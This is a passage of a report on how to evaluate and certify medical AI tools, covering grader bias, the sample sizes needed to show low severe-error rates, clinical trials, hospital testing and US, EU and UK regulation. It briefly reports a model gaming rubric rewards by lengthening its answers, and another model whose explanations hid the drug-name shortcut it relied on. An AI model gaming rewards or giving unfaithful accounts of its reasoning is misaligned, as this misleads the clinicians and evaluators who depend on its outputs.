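GPT-5 graded PanCanBench, where o3, another OpenAI model, beat Grok-4 by 1.9 points. If GPT-5 gave o3 a four-point bonus for being in the same family, Grok-4 would have ranked first without it. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of graders from several families reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Evaluators could also exclude each grader's grades for its own company's models and check whether the ranking changes.

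### Do graders favour long answers?

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. This may not be a bias, because a longer answer can cover more of what the patient needs. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found evidence that graders with a rubric seemed to reward the points covered rather than length itself. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, but models that wrote about 520 characters per answer scored no higher on average (0.868) than models that wrote about 230 (0.875). These answers were far shorter than a treatment plan, though.

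Rewarding coverage still encourages models to write longer answers, which contain more claims that could be false. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model's HealthBench answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters as it was trained to satisfy rubrics.

Some benchmarks therefore adjust for length. According to *MDIA* (2026), HealthBench Professional subtracts 0.0000294 for each character beyond 2,000, so a 5,000-character answer loses about 9 points out of 100. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also adjusts for length, but an answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero however short it is. That exception is sensible because a dangerous answer shouldn't score higher for being short.

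### What zero severe errors can show

Suppose the grading is perfect and a model makes no severe errors on 100 independent cases. It may still have been lucky. If its true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

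*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with 100 clean cases could therefore have a true rate of up to about 3%. A claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 1,000 needs 2,995 clean cases, and more if the model makes any severe errors:

| Severe errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
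| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |

Estimating an average takes far fewer cases. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) calculates that about 246 cases are enough to measure an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 points. If a model made no severe errors on those 246 cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 1.2%.

The invented prescription checker is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 dangerous combinations. To show that it meets this limit, it would need to catch all 299 in a test of 299. If only 5% of ordinary medication lists contain such a combination, evaluators would have to collect about 6,000 lists. Even a checker that misses only 1 in 200 would pass this test just 22% of the time. If the test instead used about 1,950 dangerous combinations and allowed up to 12 misses, that checker would pass about 80% of the time,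 and passing would still show that its miss rate is below 1 in 100.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on how far the model's true detection rate is from the threshold. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates that a test needs 365 critical cases to show that a model detects more than 91% of such cases, if its true rate is 95%. If the true rate is 93%, the test needs 1,535.

Grading errors weaken these claims further. If a grader catches only 80% of severe errors, finding none in 2,995 cases supports an upper limit on the severe error rate of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. False flags are easier to deal with because clinicians can check them all. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would produce about 30 flags in 2,995 cases, which clinicians could review in a day. They would also have to read a random sample of the answers the grader passed to find errors it missed.

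### Why 1,100 answers aren't 1,100 patients

NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are 11 versions of each of 100 cases, and a model that fails one version of a case will probably fail others. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of versions per case, and *ρ* is the correlation between results for versions of the same case. With 11 versions and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, so the 1,100 answers give about as much information as 183 independent ones (1,100 / 6). Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85. At 0.85, the design effect is 9.5, and the answers are equivalent to about 116 independent ones.

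If a model makes no severe errors in 1,100 independent cases, the upper limit on its severe error rate is about 0.3%. If the 1,100 cases are not independent and carry only as much information as 183 that are, the limit is about 1.6%.

Wu and colleagues account for this by resampling whole cases. They draw cases at random, with repeats, keep all versions of each, and recalculate the score. After 10,000 rounds, the spread of scores shows how much the result depends on which patients were in the test. This method fails when a model makes no severe errors, because no resample will contain any and the upper limit on the severe error rate will be zero. Evaluators should then use the rule of three, based on the number of independent cases.

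Cases can also be related in less obvious ways, such as coming from the same guideline. ODBB's 1,586 guideline items come from 69 guidelines, an average of about 23 each. Even a correlation of 0.05 between items from the same guideline would give a design effect of 2.1, so the full set would give only about as much statistical precision as 755 independent items.

### Asking the same question again

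Repeating a question shows how consistent a model is on that case, but it says little about other patients. Suppose a model makes severe errors in 10% of its answers, and the correlation between answers to the same case is 0.5:

| Test | Answers to grade | Standard error of the severe-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, asked once | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 cases, asked 10 times | 1,000 | 2.2 points |
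| 1,000 cases, asked once | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

Even unlimited repeats of the 100 cases would only reduce the standard error to 2.1 points. New cases are therefore a better use of graders' time when the aim is to estimate a rate for all patients.

The most dangerous cases are still worth repeating. A model that omits a vital steroid one time in three will usually look safe if evaluators ask only once. The rule of three applies here too, so a model that answers the same question safely 30 times could still fail it about 1 time in 10.

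### Better on average, or no more dangerous?

Many studies compare a model's average score with that of clinicians, but a model with a higher average may still make severe errors more often. Suppose a model and a group of clinicians each answer a separate set of 500 similar cases. The model averages 85 out of 100 and the clinicians 80, but the model makes severe errors in 15 cases (3%) and the clinicians in 10 (2%).

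The difference in severe errors isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the model is as safe as the clinicians. The 95% upper limit on the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so the model's true rate could be more than double the clinicians'. Wu and colleagues also detected no significant differences in severe harm rates among NOHARM's four clinical retrieval tools, but with only 100 underlying cases, this doesn't show that the tools are equally safe.

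A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the model is not worse than the clinicians by more than a margin the evaluators chose in advance. The model passes only if the upper confidence limit on the difference is below that margin. With a margin of 1 point, the model in the example fails, despite its higher average. Even if the model and the clinicians both had a true severe-error rate of 2%, each would need about 2,400 cases for the model to have an 80% chance of passing. Giving both the same cases can reduce that number, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

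Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, in this example, they could pick 3 points and declare success. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises researchers to choose the number of cases in advance, based on the smallest difference that would matter clinically. Ghafouri set a margin of 0.05 in advance for some comparisons between graders. A margin of 5 points would be far too wide for severe errors in patient care. A model could pass with a true rate of 6% when clinicians' rate was 2%, exposing four more patients in every hundred to severe harm.

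## What evidence does certification need beyond a benchmark?

A model can pass a large, carefully graded test and still do little for patients, because the person who reads its advice believes only some of it and acts on only part of that. Certification therefore needs evidence about the people who use a product as well as the answers it gives.

### Doctors who leave out good advice

Wu and colleagues recruited 101 board-certified generalists, such as family and emergency doctors, and gave each of them six NOHARM cases. For two cases, the doctors could use the internet and reference works but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use any tool, including commercial clinical AI products. Every doctor worked under all three conditions, in varying order, so a few unusually good doctors couldn't skew the comparison. The automated grader that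 had scored the models then scored the doctors' 606 plans.

Doctors with access to AI wrote higher-scoring plans, but Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and these doctors still scored below leading models working alone. Some never used the AI. Those who did often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions, the combined plans would have outscored both their own plans and GPT-5.4, so the doctors' plans and the model's suggestions each included good actions missing from the other. The number of messages in a conversation had almost no correlation with the score (−0.08).

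The doctors' omissions may not all have been mistakes. Many involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may do without writing them down, and the grader was strict about steps that a plan only implied. Studying what doctors order for real patients would show how much of the gap comes from differences in care rather than from steps left unwritten. Either way, a vendor who quoted GPT-5.4's own score would overstate how good a doctor's plan becomes with its help.

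The gap was much wider in the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, where members of the public did far worse with a model's help than the models did alone. In the trial, neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure. A developer who saves money by having a second language model play the patient could therefore miss it.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

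Both of those studies used written cases. To find out what happens to patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics in Kenya. AI Consult checks a clinician's notes during the visit and raises an alert, coloured red for the most serious problems. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whose treatment had failed within 14 days:

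| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After the team adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have made no difference. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer who had the tool and 24 saw one who didn't, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

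Reviewers who read the notes from 2,000 visits preferred those written with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Patients may have done no better because about 98% in each group had no treatment failure, which left little to improve. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. In 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and 4% as unsafe to some degree, but clinicians followed it fully only about 20% of the time. The experts thought the clinician's decision was justified in 28% of these cases.

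The paper's abstract and the University of Birmingham's press statement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, both describe the tool as safe. According to the paper's discussion, however, the trial was too small to detect rare harms and had no non-inferiority margin set in advance. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

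*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool at the same clinic network, covered 39,849 visits and had co-authors from OpenAI. It linked the tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, so a hospital that knew only that study might well have expected the tool to improve patients' health. The Kenyan trial tested only one tool, so it can't show whether benchmark scores predict outcomes. Testing that would require several models with different scores, used in similar clinics.

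Outcome trials could be easier in cancer care, where bad outcomes are more common. Suppose a tool cuts the rate of some harm by a quarter. If the harm affects 2% of patients, a trial needs about 10,800 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it affects 20%, as hospital admission might during a harsh course of chemotherapy, about 900 per group would be enough. Both numbers rise if the trial assigns the tool by clinician instead of by patient. The trial would also have to last longer than 14 days, because immune-related adverse events can start months into treatment.

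In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a design that falls between reviewing notes and waiting for patient outcomes. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians who examined and treated the same patients compared the versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. A reviewer who has met the patient can notice a problem that the notes leave out. A cancer pharmacist could likewise find omissions by asking patients to bring in every medicine they take, including herbal tablets.

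### Testing the software a hospital actually runs

US hospitals already have a test of this kind for ordinary prescribing software. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospitals on safety, provides made-up patients and dangerous medication orders, which hospital staff enter into their own prescribing system to see whether it warns them (Leapfrog Group, 2024). For example, they might enter a patient on warfarin and then order capecitabine.

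Leapfrog Group (2010) gave each adult hospital 10 test patients and 50 orders. Between June 2008 and January 2010, 214 hospitals took the test. On average, their systems missed 52% of the routine errors and 32.8% of the potentially fatal ones, according to Health Imaging's *Leapfrog*. Nearly all the hospitals did better after adjusting their systems, though some improvement may have come from knowing what the test looked for.

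These results are a good reason to test the product as installed. Two hospitals can buy the same software and turn on different alerts, and a test in the vendor's office would miss that difference. A language model's output also depends on local settings, such as the instructions the hospital gives it and the layout of the hospital's medication lists.

The Leapfrog Group's pass mark for hospital ordering systems would be too low for certifying a cancer product. Its *Prepare for CPOE Tool* requires hospitals to enter at least 85% of inpatient orders by computer and their systems to warn about at least 60% of the test errors, so a system can miss four in ten of those errors and still pass. The hypothetical prescription checker is allowed to miss only 1 in 100. A version of the test for language models would also need to repeat some orders, because a model's answers can vary, and to include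 many harmless orders.

There is some evidence that scores on the Leapfrog test relate to real harm. Leung and colleagues compared them with hospitals' rates of medication errors and injuries in 2013. AHRQ PSNet's *Relationship between medication event rates and the Leapfrog computerized physician order entry* (2014), a US government agency's summary, concludes that the test "proved to be effective". The comparison can't prove that better alerts caused the difference, since a hospital with good software may also have more pharmacists. But a cancer benchmark whose scores tracked patient injuries even this well would be much stronger evidence for certification than one backed only by expert approval.

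### What US regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but the law exempts some software that supports clinicians. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the exemption's most important condition for language models. Clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A prescription checker that shows pharmacists the evidence behind each alert might qualify, and could then be sold without FDA review. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a chatbot that gives treatment advice to patients would not qualify.

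This condition assumes that the explanation shows how the software reached its answer. Olmo 3's explanations rarely mentioned the drug-name endings it relied on, so a pharmacist could have found every stated reason sensible without learning about the shortcut.

The FDA loosened its interpretation of the exemption on 6 January 2026. It now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't define this term. This matters in oncology, where a guideline may allow both FOLFOX and CAPOX. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the new guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. The FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment. The next day, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance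 on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency had received more than 500 by November. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the FDA's discussion paper, states that the paper isn't draft or final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence companies must submit.

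*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a two-stage approach that borrows from the training of doctors. A product would first take benchmark tests and then go through "clinical confirmation", which could range from a test on past patients' data to a prospective study. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

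Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get generative AI medical devices approved, quotes the FDA in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as wanting to evaluate "the final user-facing device" instead of the model on its own. The discussion paper lists ten things to benchmark, including doses based on weight and kidney function, and would count excessive refusal as a failure. It also warns that public benchmarks can be contaminated, produce scores too close to the maximum to be useful, or use unrepresentative cases.

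The FDA's existing process can already clear products that use language models. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a narrow product supervised by clinicians, in December 2025. A language model handles UpDoc's conversations, while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. This design makes testing easier, because evaluators can check every branch of the protocol and concentrate on whether the model passes it the right facts. The bigger gap is in defining what falls under the FDA's authority. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) criticizes the FDA's paper for not clarifying which language model functions count as devices.

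### The EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the strictest. Software that recommends chemotherapy doses could easily qualify. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence for the product's stated purpose and must keep monitoring the product after sale.

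The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties such as record-keeping and human oversight for AI in devices that need this outside assessment. Those duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which also require clinical evidence for a device's intended purpose. Stricter rules on monitoring devices and reporting serious incidents took effect in June 2025.

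None of these US, EU or British rules treats a score on a public benchmark as sufficient evidence of safety. A company can include benchmark results in its application, but it has to show why they are relevant to its product and the patients it is for.

### From a score to approval

Here is how a hospital group might approve the invented prescription checker:

| Step | What happens | What would stop approval |
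|---|---|---|
| State the intended use | The vendor names version 4.1, hospital pharmacists, and adults starting cancer tablets | The vendor won't say which model the product runs on |
| Fix the thresholds | Pharmacists set the limits on missed dangers and false alarms before testing | The product misses either limit |
| Test it independently | An outside team enters unseen cases into the installed product | It does much worse than in the vendor's own test |
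| Run a silent trial | The checker reads real medication lists, but its alerts don't reach the people treating the patients | It can't read a common type of list |
| Start supervised use | Some wards get the alerts and others wait, for comparison | Pharmacists dismiss real dangers along with the false alarms |
| Monitor and retest | The hospital collects incident reports, reviews samples and repeats the test after each update | A new version misses dangers that the old one caught |

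A silent trial, which regulators call shadow deployment, catches problems that a prepared test won't, because real medication lists contain old entries, local abbreviations and medicines the patient stopped months ago. If the hospital has 100 suitable lists a day and 5% contain a dangerous combination, a 60-day trial would provide about 300 such combinations, roughly the minimum for showing a miss rate below 1 in 100. Pharmacists would have to check the lists without seeing the checker's alerts, because seeing them could make the pharmacists too ready to agree with the checker, as may have happened in the NHS medication study.

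A silent trial hides the checker's alerts from ward staff, which is an ethical problem because the checker may spot a danger that everyone else has missed. The hospital can solve this by having a pharmacist from outside the ward review serious alerts the same day and step in when one is right. A silent trial also can't show how staff react to the alerts, so the next step is supervised use, with some wards starting later than others.

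Incident reports are necessary but will miss many errors, especially omissions. If a model doesn't mention that a patient needs a kidney test, nobody may connect a later injury with the advice. Reviewing a random sample of outputs helps, but it is slow to detect rare failures. If reviewers read 500 outputs a month and the severe-error rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000, they would find about 12 severe errors in a year instead of six.

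Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale. Innolitics supports the trade, arguing that a study before approval captures only one version and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company. Monitoring can cover later versions and other patients, and Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports that the FDA said in 2025 that static benchmarks aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world settings. But there is a strong objection to the trade, which is that monitoring finds an error only after a patient has been exposed to it. Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for some early evidence when mistakes are common, mild and easy to notice, but a poor one when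 a mistake could be a fatal overdose. According to Lenz, the FDA has formally allowed this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

Updates need their own rules because many parts of a product can change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails, among others. The developer of the underlying model may also update it without the vendor asking. Gemini's results on ODBB showed that an upgrade can make a product more dangerous for a particular use. A hospital's contract should keep the version fixed or require notice of every change.

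Retesting needn't take as much work as the first test. Suppose the hospital reruns 1,950 dangerous combinations after an update, and only 60 change from flagged to unflagged or the reverse. Pharmacists can concentrate on those 60, and should do so even if the total number of misses stays at ten, because the ten may now include a fatal combination. Some cases need replacing at each retest, or the vendor could gradually tune the product to the test.

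People disagree about who should do all this work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they believe the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That argument is good for the model itself, which a hospital can't inspect, but weaker for local settings and staff habits, which the developer may never see. The Leapfrog results suggest that hospitals can fix many faults in their own systems once a test reveals them.

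### Who runs the test, and who advertises the result?

Companies build many of the benchmarks in this field. OpenAI made HealthBench, iFlytek employees wrote a medication test on which an iFlytek product scored highest, and CSEDB has nine authors who work for the developer of its top-scoring model. Each company had a chance to choose tasks and scoring rules that suited its product, though this doesn't prove that the results are wrong.

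Companies also use independent benchmarks as advertising. AMBOSS, which sells medical reference software, announced in July 2026 that its AI ranked first on NOHARM (*Independent benchmark*, 2026). It reported a severe-harm rate of 2.9%, the lowest of any system tested. It also named three rival clinical tools that it had "surpassed", although Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe harm among the four tools.

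Four months later, Medscape claimed a higher score in a press release on PMLiVE, reporting 88.6% on NOHARM for its Clarus model, compared with 86.2% for the best published competitor. It also reported 85.0% on HealthBench Professional. According to the release, the test covered Medscape's "underlying AI models", so a hospital would still need to test the product its doctors use. Wu and colleagues had published 30% of NOHARM's cases in June 2026, so any system tested on the benchmark after that date needs a fresh check for contamination.

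Academic benchmarks can have conflicts of interest too. Two of NOHARM's three senior authors report consulting as visiting researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, and one of its two lead authors is a paid consultant for companies including Meta and Google DeepMind. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Google, and readers can check for it because the paper discloses these ties.

Certification requires independent testing as well as disclosure. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that graders, whether experts or language models, should be independent of both the company selling the product and the developer of its model. A testing company that depends on vendors for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, so hospitals could pool their money and hire the testers themselves. The contract should require the testers to publish failures as well as passes, because a vendor that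 can hide bad results could keep paying for tests until it passed one.

### The cost of waiting

Strict certification can harm patients by keeping a useful tool from them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would gain from lighter rules, but the risk of harm from delay is real. On NOHARM, doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than following any of the models, and a patient who waits months for a specialist may be in a similar position.

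The case for strict certification is that a faulty software update can give the same wrong dose in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, whereas a careless doctor endangers only their own patients. Clinicians who trust a product may also stop checking it, and patients usually can't check it themselves.

Suppose pharmacists miss 30 of every 1,000 dangerous drug combinations. A new checker would lower that to 20 if it works, but raise it to 35 if pharmacists rely on it and stop looking for themselves. Over a year with 10,000 such combinations, waiting for more evidence would lead to 100 more misses than releasing the checker if it works, and 50 fewer if it doesn't. Releasing it immediately would therefore lead to fewer expected misses if the chance that it works is above one in three.

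Instead of releasing the checker everywhere or waiting, a hospital group could give it to half its wards, picked at random, and compare the two halves. Some patients would benefit straight away, and the group would learn whether the checker works before extending it. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in about 12 weeks, and the language model cost four cents per patient, so such a trial needn't take years or require expensive computing.

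The evidence required before even a limited release should depend on what the product does. A chatbot that explains what a RAS test is could start after fairly light testing, provided it reliably refers patients with urgent symptoms to a doctor. The prescription checker needs the full sequence, although a pharmacist can still catch its mistakes before they reach the patient. An agent that changed chemotherapy doses on its own would first need a prospective trial that stops early if severe errors exceed a set limit.
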